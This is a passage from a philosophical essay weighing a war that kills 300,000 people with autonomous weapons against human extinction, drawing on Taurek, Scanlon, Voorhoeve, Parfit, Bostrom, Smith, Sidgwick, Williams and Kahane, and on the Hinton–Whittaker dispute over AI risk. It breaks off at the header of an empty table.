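Many people who would never toss Taurek's coin also refuse to add up every kind of harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon described Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station by equipment that has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thought they should free him at once, however many people were watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that this view was common, though he was posting during a World Cup and may not have been entirely serious.

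When every harm is a death, Scanlon's reasoning favours saving the larger group. If one person is in danger on each side, the case is a tie. If a second person joins one side and her presence changes nothing, she can reasonably complain that her life has counted for nothing. The rescuers should therefore save the two, without combining their losses. Tim Henning also defends saving the larger group without adding up claims. He gives each person in danger an equal vote. In a vote between the war and extinction, nobody would have a selfish reason to choose extinction.

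Alex Voorhoeve's limited aggregation lets some lesser harms add up against a death but not others. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, imagined a health official who can save one young adult's life or use the same money to prevent many cases of paraplegia. He thought that enough cases of paraplegia would outweigh the death, but that no number of mild headaches would. He reported an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list, in which 64 percent agreed with him on both comparisons. Another 31 percent would save the life in both cases, and 4 percent thought that enough of either harm could outweigh it. He acknowledged that these respondents were not typical of the public, or probably even of philosophers.

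His test for whether a harm counts is whether a person may avoid it rather than save a stranger's life. Someone may spend their own money to avoid becoming paraplegic, even if that money could have cured a stranger's fatal illness, but may not do so to avoid a headache. Claims that pass the test are relevant, and the official should satisfy the relevant claims with the greatest total strength. Mann (2026) calls such views a middle ground between adding up everything and adding up nothing.

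The exact boundary is disputed. Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, criticises the philosopher Frances Kamm for holding that even 10,000 people's claims to escape paraplegia could not outweigh one person's claim to escape death. That dispute does not affect a comparison between the war and extinction, because everyone involved stands to lose their life. All the claims are therefore relevant and about equally strong, so the larger group's claims outweigh the smaller group's.

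| View | 300,000 deaths or a million other people's deaths | The war or extinction | How many times worse extinction is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taurek | Neither is worse | Extinction is worse, given the Pareto principle | No answer |
| Parfit | The million deaths are worse | Extinction is worse | About 27,000, if each death adds the same amount |
| Scanlon | Save the million | Prevent extinction | No answer |
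| Voorhoeve | Save the million | Prevent extinction | About 27,000, by total strength of claims |

The four views agree on how the war compares with extinction, though only two give a ratio. The war is not a mild harm under any of them.

Limited aggregation lets a grave harm exclude smaller ones from consideration, so it might seem to help someone who wants to disregard the war. Critics object that this feature allows an option that will not be chosen to reverse the choice between two others. Suppose an official can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, and the fingers outweigh the paraplegia. The official then gains a third option, saving one person from death. A lost finger is too small a harm to count against a life, so the fingers are excluded, and the official should now prevent the paraplegia.

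Voorhoeve answered that promises work in the same way. You may keep your spare room empty, although it would be generous to lend it to an asylum seeker. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker and explain why to your friend. The promise changes what you should do even though you break it. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, defends such views against a different objection, that merging groups with claims of different strengths can turn winners into losers.

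The lost fingers don't count because one person's lost finger is trivial beside another person's death. But someone killed by a drone in the war loses as much as someone killed in an extinction, so each of the 300,000 victims still counts in full even when extinction is possible.

### Fifteen doublings

Doubling a toll of 300,000 deaths six times gives about 19 million, roughly the toll of the First World War. Eight doublings give 77 million, a little more than the toll of the Second World War. Fourteen give 4.9 billion, and a fifteenth would exceed the world population of 8.2 billion, so the last step to extinction is less than a full doubling.

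Anyone who calls the war moderate and extinction extreme has to switch words at some point as the death toll doubles. If no doubling could turn a moderate harm into an extreme one, extinction would be moderate too. This resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap. The version with deaths is easier to answer, because a grain is almost nothing, while a doubling kills as many people again as had already died. It is not absurd to call 38 million deaths extreme and 19 million moderate, as long as the speaker admits that the boundary could have gone elsewhere.

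The word "moderate" is hard to defend because of the other harms it would have to cover. With a boundary between 19 million and 38 million deaths, the First World War was a moderate harm. Most people would reject that and move the boundary down. They would probably also refuse to call 4.8 million deaths moderate, and move it down again. Each move brings the boundary closer to 300,000 deaths, and anyone who calls that many deaths moderate needs an independent reason to stop above that number.

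The step from 4.9 billion deaths to extinction is the smallest in the chain when measured by death toll, an increase of about two thirds, but the largest when measured by survivors, who fall from 3.3 billion to none. If extinction is different in kind, it is because humanity and its future would be gone, a loss that repeatedly doubling the death toll does not account for.

Even this break is not entirely sharp, because a disaster that leaves survivors can still raise the risk of extinction by a little or a lot. Ten thousand survivors in one fertile valley would probably have descendants, while fifty people scattered across several continents probably would not. Between these cases the chance of recovery falls gradually, and one more death may barely change it.

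Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake is compatible with Taurek's refusal to add up different people's losses. Someone could think the end of humanity would be bad in the way that destroying Michelangelo's *Pietà* would be bad, without having to add one person's loss to another's.

If extinction is a different kind of harm from war, it is not at the top of the scale that wars belong to, so comparing the war with extinction cannot show that the war is a moderate harm.

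### When no number of wars would be enough

Someone who believes in a break in kind may go further and say that no number of wars could be as bad as extinction. Philosophers call this lexical superiority, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Parfit gives an example from John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century theologian, who thought that one minor sin was worse than the most extreme agony of all mankind.

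Parfit rejected the idea that a day of agony is worse than any number of days of minor pain. A person who had to undergo a thousand of the minor pains might well prefer the agony, so some number of lesser pains is worse. This test works because one person can undergo all the pains being compared. Nobody can live through both thousands of wars and an extinction to compare them, so the test doesn't rule out the lexical view that extinction is worse than any number of wars.

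The view is harder to defend when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a government can either prevent the war for certain or reduce the probability of extinction by an amount *d*. If extinction is *k* times as bad as the war, the second option does more good on average when *d* × *k* is greater than 1. When *k* is 27,000, the government should prefer the second option only if it cuts the risk by more than one in 27,000. As *k* grows, a smaller cut is enough. If extinction is lexically worse, any cut is enough, even one in a trillion trillion, and the government should let 300,000 people die to achieve it.

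On the lexical view, the deaths would almost never affect a decision in practice. They would matter only when two options carried exactly the same probability of extinction, which is rare in large decisions. The war would presumably change that probability a little, by slowing research or setting governments against each other, and this tiny change would matter more than all 300,000 deaths. If the war lowered the probability, it would count as good on balance, which few people who worry about extinction would accept.

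A defender could ignore very small probabilities, such as any change below one in 100,000, but the right choice would then depend on whether officials put safety measures in one budget or in many. Suppose a thousand measures would each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. Each measure alone is below the threshold, so preventing a single death takes precedence over it. A programme combining all of them would reduce the risk by one in a thousand, and would therefore take precedence over preventing any number of deaths.

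A finite ratio, even a very large one, avoids these results. It implies that some enormous number of wars would be as bad as extinction, but that seems much easier to accept.

### Outcomes that are on a par

A ratio still requires every outcome to have an exact amount of badness. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason to doubt this when she argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. She calls this relation parity.

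Muñoz illustrates the idea with a choice between coffee and tea. The coffee is smoother and the tea is fresher, and neither seems better overall. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to the coffee would make it better than the tea. But a slightly nicer temperature would improve the coffee without clearly making it better than the tea.

Two harms can be hard to compare without being equally bad. Suppose one country suffers a war that kills 300,000 people. In another, a dictator uses autonomous weapons to stay in power for a century, killing few people but leaving nobody free. It may be hard to say which outcome is worse. If they were equally bad, saving one person from the war would make the dictatorship worse, but it is hard to believe that a single life would settle the comparison.

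Single numbers cannot represent outcomes that are on a par, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Ranges can represent them. Suppose the badness of the war is anywhere from 1 to 10, the dictatorship from 2 to 8, and extinction from 100,000 to 10 billion (invented figures, in arbitrary units). The first two ranges overlap, so neither of those outcomes is worse than the other. Extinction's range lies entirely above the war's, so extinction is worse, by a factor of anywhere from 10,000 to 10 billion. A person can therefore be sure that extinction is much worse without committing to a particular ratio.

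Parity doesn't help someone who wants to deny that extinction is worse than the war, because the difference between 300,000 deaths and everyone's death is large. A small improvement to one of two things may leave them on a par, but a large one usually doesn't. Muñoz remarks that if somebody kept improving the coffee in different ways, it could eventually be the better drink even though the tea was still fresher.

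### Bad outcomes and wrong acts

War is something people do, as well as something that happens to its victims. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, about a hundred times the minimum estimate of deaths in the Rwandan genocide. The pandemic was much worse by number of deaths, but nobody committed it. The genocide was among the gravest wrongs of the century, and the pandemic's larger death toll doesn't make the genocide a moderate wrong.

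Even someone who refuses to compare harms by counting people can recognise such wrongs. Taurek thought that if the five strangers attacked David and took his drug, they would be murderers, even though five people would live and one would die. Likewise, each person a weapon unjustly kills has a complaint against whoever launched it, and the possibility of a larger disaster doesn't weaken that complaint.

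Two wars with the same death toll can also differ greatly in how wrong the killing is. Many of the deaths may be justified, though still sad, if soldiers use autonomous weapons to defend their country against an invading army. But if a government uses the same weapons to hunt an ethnic minority, every death is a murder. Neither the number 300,000 nor the label "moderate harm" distinguishes these cases.

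Extinction can involve grave wrongs too. If a company knowingly ran a 10 percent risk of killing everyone in order to beat its competitors, it would do something terribly wrong even if everyone survived. An asteroid that killed everyone would be a far worse outcome, though no one would have done wrong. Newman's ranking of sin above pain would make a single murder worse than the asteroid, which shows how misleading it can be to put badness and wrongness on the same scale. It is hard to say whether the company's gamble would be more wrong than a deliberate genocide, and the ratio of their death tolls doesn't settle it.

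The difference matters most to people who might do the killing. A commander needs a much stronger reason to kill a thousand civilians than to fail to save a thousand from a flood. If a donor could save the same number of people from either a massacre or a flood, it is less clear that the wrongness of the massacre should decide the choice, since as many people would live either way. Voorhoeve deliberately limited his argument to natural harms, so his method of adding up claims doesn't show how to weigh killings against other deaths.

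Some critics think killing by machine adds a wrong that doesn't depend on the number of victims. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack both morality and mortality. A person who decides to kill can understand what death means and can hold back, whereas an autonomous weapon matches sensor data to a target profile. On this view, letting the weapon select a person to kill violates that person's dignity, even if the attack is lawful and the death is quick.

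The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) doubted that the victims' dignity depends on whether a human controls the weapon. Someone whose home is attacked from the air has much the same reason for terror whether or not the aircraft has a pilot. Artillery crews and bomber pilots often know nothing about the individuals they kill, and a landmine has no operator when it explodes. Human attention does not guarantee respect either, since many victims of the Rwandan genocide were killed by neighbours who knew their names.

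Supporters of the objection can answer that older weapons may also violate dignity, and that a neighbour with a machete can still refuse to kill, as some Rwandans did. The first answer is fair, but it makes the objection one about impersonal killing in general, with autonomous weapons as only the latest example. The second is a strong reason to fear these weapons, but it mainly concerns how many people would survive, and it doesn't show that a death by machine is less dignified than a death by machete. The objection is weaker when a drone attacks a tank, and most convincing when a weapon picks out people by face or apparent ethnicity, because somebody has then reduced them in advance to a pattern to be destroyed.

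If the objection is correct, its effect on the comparison depends on how extinction happens. If AI systems killed everyone with machines, all 8.2 billion victims would suffer the same indignity as the 300,000, and the ratio would not change. If an asteroid killed everyone, the war would be worse than extinction in one respect for the 300,000 people who die either way. The Pareto principle would then no longer rank the two outcomes, because each would be better for somebody. Almost everyone would still say that the indignity to 300,000 people matters less than the deaths of all the others, but they would have to weigh one group's loss against another's to reach that judgment.

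## Whose viewpoint counts, and the charge of parochialism

People who compare the war with extinction live in one country and one century, usually far from the fighting, and each side of the debate suspects that the other's circumstances have distorted its judgment. Some people who worry about extinction think it is parochial to dwell on the victims of a single war, who are a small group and happen to be near in time. Their critics think people call 300,000 deaths moderate only when they expect to be safe themselves.

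### Smith's earthquake and Sidgwick's universe

Adam Smith described the bias towards what is near in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He asked readers to imagine that an earthquake had swallowed up China and everyone in it. A humane man in Europe would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is and perhaps wonder how trade would be affected. Then he would go back to his business or his amusements. If he knew he would lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight, but he would snore soundly over "the ruin of a hundred millions of his brethren", provided he never saw them.

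Smith then asked whether this man would let the hundred million die to save his finger. He thought the world had never produced anyone wicked enough to consider it. This puzzled him, because the man plainly feels more distress over his finger than over their deaths. He answered that reason and conscience overrule these feelings, because through them the man recognises that he is one of a multitude and no better than anyone else in it.

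Smith compared this correction to eyesight. From the room where he wrote, the distant mountains seemed no larger than the little window he saw them through. He could compare them properly with the things around him only by imagining himself at another spot, about equally far from both. He thought a person weighing his own interests against a stranger's likewise has to take the view of a third person who has no special connection with either of them.

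The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called this third person's viewpoint "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he took it to be self-evident that, from this viewpoint, one individual's good matters no more than another's. He also held that a later moment should not count for less merely because it is later. The happiness of people not yet born therefore matters as much as anyone's, except that nobody can be sure how an action will affect them or whether they will exist at all. Sidgwick applied this to extinction, writing that if everyone refused to have children, it would be the greatest crime a utilitarian could conceive of.

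Toby Ord and William MacAskill have recently used Sidgwick's principle to criticise people who favour the present over the future. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, quote Ord, who finds it "profoundly parochial" to risk humanity's future for an advantage that only the present will enjoy. He argues that this favours a tiny minority over the overwhelming majority who have yet to be born. MacAskill asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, one after another, and to consider what they would then want people to do now.

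Ord's accusation applies only to people who would gamble with the future, and somebody can grieve for 300,000 strangers without doing that. MacAskill's thought experiment gives even less support to the word "moderate". Someone who lived through every life would also live through the 300,000 lives that the drones cut short, and would experience each death as the victim did. They would not remember the war as mild, even though they would certainly want to prevent extinction, probably more than anything else.

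### "Mere ripples"

The remark that critics quote most often comes from a passage in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) on why people might handle such risks badly. Bostrom argued that humanity learned to cope with danger by trial and error. His examples include dangerous animals, poisonous foods, the industrial disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal, the two world wars, the black plague and AIDS. He granted that these events were tragic for the people immediately affected, but wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst of them were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He added that they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, and had not determined the long-term fate of the species.

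Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom is more careful. He classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as an "endurable" global risk because humanity could eventually recover from it, but he adds that this does not make it acceptable or minor. He calls such a war, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, "extremely horrible". So it would be unfair to say he thought the Second World War was a mild harm.

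The philosopher Émile Torres, who once worked on existential risk and became one of the field's fiercest critics, still thinks Bostrom's "ripples" remark is callous. Torres objects that it makes the Holocaust a ripple, and fears that people who believed it might excuse almost any atrocity, since the harm would look small beside the future it was supposed to protect. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, similarly complains that Bostrom's categories would not count world wars or the enslavement of much of the world as existential. That complaint is weaker, because Bostrom was only defining a term there, whereas he chose "ripples" as a description.

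In The Irish Times' *Does the scale of the universe make human life pointless?*, the philosopher Nick Hughes distinguishes something's influence from its value. He says that no individual has much influence on the universe, but humanity may still matter a great deal in the grand scheme of things. The same distinction applies to a massacre. It could leave the distant future unchanged and still be terrible, because the victims' deaths are bad whether or not the victims would have altered the course of history.

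Bostrom's claim about total suffering does concern value, but it is true only if "significantly" means "as a share". The Second World War killed about 70 million people, roughly one in 1,700 of the 117 billion who demographers estimate have ever been born. That share is small, but the absolute number is large. Bostrom's 2006 restatement, published on the site of IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, is easier to defend because it drops the sentence about total suffering. It keeps the ripples metaphor and the remark about the long-term fate of the species.

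Even the claim about influence fits badly with the rest of the 2002 paper. Bostrom identifies the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that people created, because some of the scientists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb came out of a wartime programme, and if the Second World War introduced man-made existential risk, it is a strange example of an event that made no difference to humanity's prospects. Bostrom could reply that the war has not *determined* those prospects, since humanity is still here, but if the outcome is still open, it is too early to call the war a ripple.

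Contrasting "the people immediately affected" with "humankind as a whole" is also odd, because the victims are part of humankind. The contrast makes sense only if humankind is a single long-lived individual who is wounded and recovers. A person who cuts a finger loses thousands of cells and is well again within a week, and nobody mourns the cells because they had no lives of their own to lose. But the people who died at Stalingrad lost their own lives, and the recovery of the species did not help them.

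### The safety of the speaker

In early May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google to warn that machines might take control from people. He told CNN's Jake Tapper that he wanted to "blow the whistle" (Korn, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*). Tapper also asked him about Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. (Google maintains that she resigned.) The paper argued, among other things, that these systems reproduce racist and sexist views. Hinton answered that Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines outsmarting people and taking over, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023).

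Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, replied within days. She had helped to organise Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She says the company later pushed her out, which it denies. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called it stunning that anyone could say the harms AI was already doing to black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers were not existential. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me." She added that he was rich and had invested in AI companies, so only a machine that took power away from men like him could threaten him.

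The sentence about "me" is Whittaker's account of what Hinton meant, and Hinton rejected something close to it. When Rolling Stone asked whether he stood by his remark, he said that humans being replaced as the leading intelligence was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but that these were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". He considered bias and discrimination the lesser harm but denied that they were mild.

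Hinton's word "existentially" invited the misunderstanding. Outside the study of existential risk, a threat is existential if it endangers the existence of whoever faces it. Neither Hinton nor Whittaker was talking about war, but the ambiguity would have been worse if they had been, because a drone chasing a man across a field is an existential threat to him in the ordinary sense.

Their disagreement was also partly factual. Whittaker saw no evidence that large models had a "spark of consciousness", and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. Consciousness is probably irrelevant, since a drone can kill without it. If she was right that a takeover was a fantasy, extinction by AI is less likely, but it would be just as bad. About 7 billion of the 8.2 billion people it killed would be in Asia, Africa and Latin America, so it would not be bad only for men like Hinton.

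Rumman Chowdhury, who led a team on the ethics of machine learning at Twitter, told Rolling Stone that the people most worried about doom seldom suffer from inequality, because they are wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to escape it. She said they therefore think the world's biggest problem is whether an AI could set off a nuclear weapon. Jecker and colleagues say something similar about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They argue that its advocates claim to speak for all humanity but come mostly from the technology industry and the effective altruism movement. Jecker and colleagues cite a description in *Time* of the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a degree, living in North America or Europe.

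Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, extend the argument from individuals to regions. Writing for the AI Now Institute, they contend that discussions of existential risk reflect the concerns of rich northern countries. How dangerous a hazard is depends on who is exposed to it and how well they can cope. If automation closes a call centre, a rich state can support its workers, while a poorer one may leave them with no income. Singh and Vale conclude that people in the South already face risks from AI of "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the ones that worry the North. Their first example is autonomous weapons, which they argue northern countries develop and then test and use on southern populations.

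The evidence for this is mixed. Much of it concerns American strikes with remotely piloted drones in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. The essay also cites the Turkish drones in Libya, but Libyans used those against other Libyans. Since the essay appeared, the largest drone war in history has taken place in Europe.

"Equivalent magnitude" is wrong by a factor of thousands as a claim about numbers of deaths, but it is more plausible as a claim about what a population stands to lose. The Pacific state of Vanuatu has about 330,000 people. If the war killed 300,000 of them, it would come close to ending a nation, and it would not comfort the survivors that only one person in 27,000 had died worldwide. In his paper, Bostrom calls the annihilation of a people a local terminal risk and notes that it has happened to several Native American nations.

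A short post on a forum for effective altruists proposes another name, "atrocity risk". The writer complains that the movement neglects everything between public health and existential risk, and asks why halving the population isn't also a major concern. The post draws on selectorate theory from political science, which holds that rulers look after the people whose support they need to stay in power. On this view, governments that automate their work need fewer people, so they have less reason to care about the rest. The writer expects this to lead to proxy wars, and attributes the movement's neglect partly to a Western and white outlook.

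The post attracted few readers, and a commenter pointed out that effective altruists had already written about permanent totalitarian rule and coups that rely on AI. But the mechanism fits autonomous weapons well, because a ruler who has them needs fewer soldiers as well as fewer clerks. The name is also better than "moderate harm", because it describes what somebody did to the victims rather than how far they were from extinction. It cannot replace a number, however, because it covers both 300,000 deaths and the death of half of humanity.

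### Whether a standpoint changes a harm or only how vivid it is

Suppose a survey found that everyone who called the war a moderate harm lived in a peaceful city. That would help explain why they used the word, but it would not show that they were wrong. People can argue well or badly whether they are safe or under fire. Someone whose brother has just died may think no disaster could be worse, but that is not evidence about how bad extinction would be.

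A speaker's position matters more when a judgment has no supporting argument and can't be checked. That is roughly the case with calling these deaths "moderate", since speakers decide for themselves what the word covers and their own comfort can easily influence that decision. The claim that extinction would be worse than the war is different, because people can follow the argument for it whatever their situation. A woman sheltering from drones in a cellar can see that it would be worse still if everyone else died too. The charge of speaking from safety therefore has some force against calling the deaths moderate, but very little against ranking extinction as worse.

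One way to test a speaker's use of "moderate" is to ask whether they would apply it to the deaths of their own colleagues. Some of the best-known centres for research on existential risk have had their offices in Oxford and Cambridge, which together have a little over 300,000 inhabitants. If autonomous weapons killed everyone in both cities, it is hard to believe that the surviving researchers would call this a moderate harm, although they might well still say that extinction would be worse. Someone who would use the word for the deaths of strangers, but not for the same number of deaths among colleagues, is responding to how close they are to the dead rather than to the size of the harm.

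Smith's comparison with eyesight suggests the same answer. When he imagined himself closer to the mountains, they looked bigger, but he did not think they had grown. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, applies this to suffering. If pain is bad because of how it feels, then a given pain is as bad in a vast universe as in a tiny one, and as bad at the edge as at the centre. A person looking down from a height may find it harder to care about someone in pain below, but the pain is no less bad. Taking a wide view should mean taking more into account without losing sight of what we already knew about the people who are suffering.

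Distance in time works the same way, and the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey took both sides on discounting the future within three years. In a 1925 talk to a discussion society, he said that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that this was a long way off and its present value "at compound discount is almost nothing". In a 1928 paper on saving, he called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on weakness of the imagination. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the deaths of 8.2 billion people 350 years from now would count for less than 300,000 deaths today.

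The later Ramsey was right if the only reason for discounting future deaths is that the future seems faint. This supports people who worry about extinction, because deaths in 2376 will be as bad for the people who die as deaths are now. But by the same principle, we shouldn't discount the deaths of the war's victims just because they seem faint from 3,000 kilometres away.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, doubt that the wide view is as neutral as it looks. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a calculation about it can seem to come from no particular viewpoint. They argue that in practice the calculation favours whatever is easy to count and neglects considerations such as dignity and justice, because nobody knows how to quantify them. This is a good objection to a calculation that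 compares extinction with wrongful arrests. It has less force here, because 300,000 deaths are as easy to count as 8.2 billion, although the calculation does leave out whether the 300,000 were murdered.

Kahane offers a more respectable meaning for "moderate" than any of these. He separates a thing's value from its significance, which is how much attention and concern it merits. A thing's significance can change with what else is in view, even when its value stays the same. Someone who has just witnessed a terrible accident should not be fretting about a stain on their suit, though the stain is as bad as it was before. After a week among wounded soldiers in the American Civil War, Walt Whitman wrote to his mother that nothing people ordinarily called trouble seemed worth talking about.

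A defender of "moderate" could argue that the war, like the stain, is as bad as it ever was but merits less concern beside extinction than it would by itself. "Moderate" would then describe how much attention the deaths deserve, and the defender would have given up the idea that they are a lesser harm than they seemed. The comparison is also too convenient. People stop noticing stains and everyday troubles beside a tragedy because these were trivial to begin with, whereas Whitman did not stop noticing the wounded soldiers when he remembered that there were other hospitals.

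### From humanity to the cosmos

People who take the wide view to argue that the war is a moderate harm cannot easily avoid concluding the same about extinction. The war kills one in 27,000 of the people alive. If that small share makes the war moderate, extinction should also be moderate when humanity is a small share of something larger.

Kahane gives an estimate of about 300 sextillion stars (3 followed by 23 zeros) in the observable universe. Suppose there are 27,000 civilizations among them, each about as populous as humanity. Human extinction would then take the same share of all those lives as the war takes of humanity, so by the same standard it would be a moderate harm. This requires only about one civilization for every ten billion billion stars. If one star in a trillion had a civilization, there would be 300 billion civilizations, and the share of all lives lost in human extinction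 would be about 11 million times smaller than the share of humanity lost in the war.

In the 1925 talk, which Kahane quotes, Ramsey refused to be humbled by the large number of stars, because "they cannot think or love". He described his picture of the world as "drawn in perspective, and not like a model to scale", with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. Kahane agrees that empty space does not reduce the concern people deserve. A person crying out in a vast empty hall deserves as much concern as one in a cupboard. Kahane argues that if life exists only on Earth, people and animals are the only things in the universe that matter, and humanity has immense cosmic significance.

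That answer deals with the stars but not with any inhabitants. Kahane accepts that if there are many other civilizations, humanity's significance is "massively diluted", and nobody knows whether there are. Someone who infers that a harm is moderate from its small share of the whole would have to find out before deciding whether human extinction was a serious matter. Kahane avoids this absurdity because, on his account, the discovery of other civilizations would change only humanity's significance, not the badness of 8.2 billion deaths.

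Bernard Williams rejected the idea that humans have a measurable importance in the scheme of things. *The Human Prejudice* traces this idea to Christianity, whose followers assumed that God was watching. Some modern writers still measure humanity's cosmic importance but rank it very low, as Bertrand Russell did when he lamented the tininess of the Earth. Williams thought they confused the claim that human activities fail a test of cosmic significance with the claim that there is no such test. He argued that if there is no cosmic point of view, humanity cannot look small from it, and that people are important from the only point of view they have, which is their own.

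Williams denied that concern for human beings needs a further justification in terms of what the universe would prefer. People who hear that someone is trapped in a burning building mobilise a rescue for that reason alone, without first working out what proportion of humanity is inside. On this view, extinction can be grave even if it doesn't matter to the universe, but anybody who relies on the argument must also accept that the war's 300,000 victims warrant concern simply because they are human.

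Limiting concern to humanity also makes it awkward to accuse others of parochialism. Williams explains special concern for humans as loyalty to one's own species, and compares it to loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group. He imagines benevolent, highly competent aliens who offer to run the Earth and painlessly remove any human peculiarities that get in the way. Some people would resist in the name of humanity, and he thinks their appeal would make moral sense. But someone who defends loyalty to the species cannot object to a Ukrainian caring most about Ukrainians simply because that is loyalty too. They need a separate argument for drawing the line at the species.

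Kahane thinks Williams was wrong to dismiss the cosmic question, because Williams confused the source of value with the scope of a judgment. Even if things have value only because creatures like us care about them, people can still ask how much a thing matters when they take everything into account, just as someone who believes that humans invented mathematics can still calculate the age of the universe. Kahane calls the cosmic standpoint a view of everywhere, as opposed to a view from nowhere. Their disagreement makes little difference to the comparison between the war and extinction, because either there is no wider viewpoint or the victims' deaths are just as bad when seen from it.

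Another way to end the regress might be to consider only what human decisions can affect. That would exclude people in distant galaxies, whom nobody on Earth can help or harm, and include the whole future of humanity. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to consider, but it also includes the war and everything else that people do to each other, and it gives no reason to judge a harm by its share of everything included.

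Bostrom's own case against extinction doesn't depend on shares. The loss of the 10¹⁶ future lives in his 2013 estimate is just as great however many aliens there are. Counting losses is the right way to protect the case against extinction from the regress, and Sagan and Parfit can do it too. But someone who counts losses without dividing by the size of the universe has no reason to divide a war's deaths by the world's population. On this measure, extinction is still enormously worse than a war that kills 300,000 people, but the number of survivors has no bearing on how bad those deaths are.

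### Impartiality without a view from nowhere

None of this requires anyone to give up impartiality. Smith's third person is an ordinary human being who has no stake in the matter but knows what it is to lose a finger or a child. He neither sides with the victims nor takes a viewpoint outside humanity, though the critics sometimes write as if those were the only alternatives. Sidgwick's principle, without its reference to the point of view of the universe, is only that one individual's good matters as much as another's. A person can apply it by looking at the situation from the position of each person involved in turn.

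Williams doubted that people could live by even this much. Some utilitarians describe an Ideal Observer, who knows about all the suffering in the world and minds it all equally, and they want people to correct their own sympathies by imagining what this observer would feel. Williams thought that taking on every creature's pain for a few seconds would be a nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet if they could. He saw caring more about some suffering than about the rest as "a condition of our existence and our sanity" rather than a prejudice.

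His nightmare should worry people who assume that a wide enough view will always favour humanity's survival. An observer who cared only about suffering might welcome extinction, provided it was quick. To condemn extinction, the observer must also care about what people's lives contain besides pain, which means seeing those lives much as the people living them do.

The objection is less damaging to the modest kind of impartiality, because Smith's third person can compare losses without feeling them all, just as a judge can award damages for a broken leg without feeling the pain. *The point of view of the universe* (Williams, 2009) raises a related objection to Sidgwick, that his standpoint separates the theory that justifies an action from the dispositions that make up a person's moral character. Someone who really experienced 300,000 deaths as a ripple would be an example of this separation.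 It is hard to see what would move such a person to protect humanity, which consists entirely of people like the ones who had died.

Thinking about each person in turn can still mistakenly make the harm seem "moderate" again. Suppose someone behind a veil of ignorance, who doesn't know which of the 8.2 billion people they are, has to say how much they fear the war. Their chance of dying in it is one in 27,000. Traffic accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the chance of dying on the road in any given year is roughly one in 7,000, and most people get into a car without thinking about it. The war therefore looks like a minor risk to this person, while extinction is certain death.

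The calculation is correct, but it measures how frightened one person should be before the war begins, not how bad the war would be. Each person's yearly risk of dying on the road is small, yet the 1.2 million road deaths a year are still a major public health disaster. Averaging also hides who bears the risk. In a real war, as on Taurek's island, many people would know whether they were among those in most danger.

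Impartiality about what matters is also compatible with caring for some people more than others. Jecker and colleagues point out that many moral traditions outside the West begin from a person's ties to family, friends and neighbours, and do not treat those ties as a bias to correct. A doctor in a town under attack who thinks only of her patients isn't wrongly parochial unless she believes that a wound in her town is worse than the same wound elsewhere. Smith thought that the happiness of the universe was God's business and that people had the humbler task of looking after themselves, their families, their friends and their country, but he did not conclude that the people of China were worth any less.

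## From how bad to how urgent

Someone who cares equally about a neighbour and a stranger in China still has limited money and time to protect them. Ranking outcomes by how bad they are doesn't settle how to use those resources, because money and time can only make a war or human extinction less likely, by an amount that is usually hard to estimate.

### The break-even point

If only people now alive count, a government that spent money to prevent the war for certain would do as much good, on average, as one that spent the same money to lower the risk of human extinction by one in 27,000.

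This break-even figure is a change in the risk of extinction, not the size of the risk. If someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, preventing extinction would be the better use of the money by a factor of more than a thousand only if the money removed the whole 5 percent.

The government can't be sure of preventing the war either. If the money would lower the war's probability by *a*, and we again count *F* future people at a weight of *w* each, the break-even reduction in extinction risk is 300,000*a* / (8.2 billion + *wF*). The table uses Sagan's figure of 500 trillion for *F*.

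| Cut in the war's probability | Only people alive now | Future people at a weight of 1/1,000 | Future people at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
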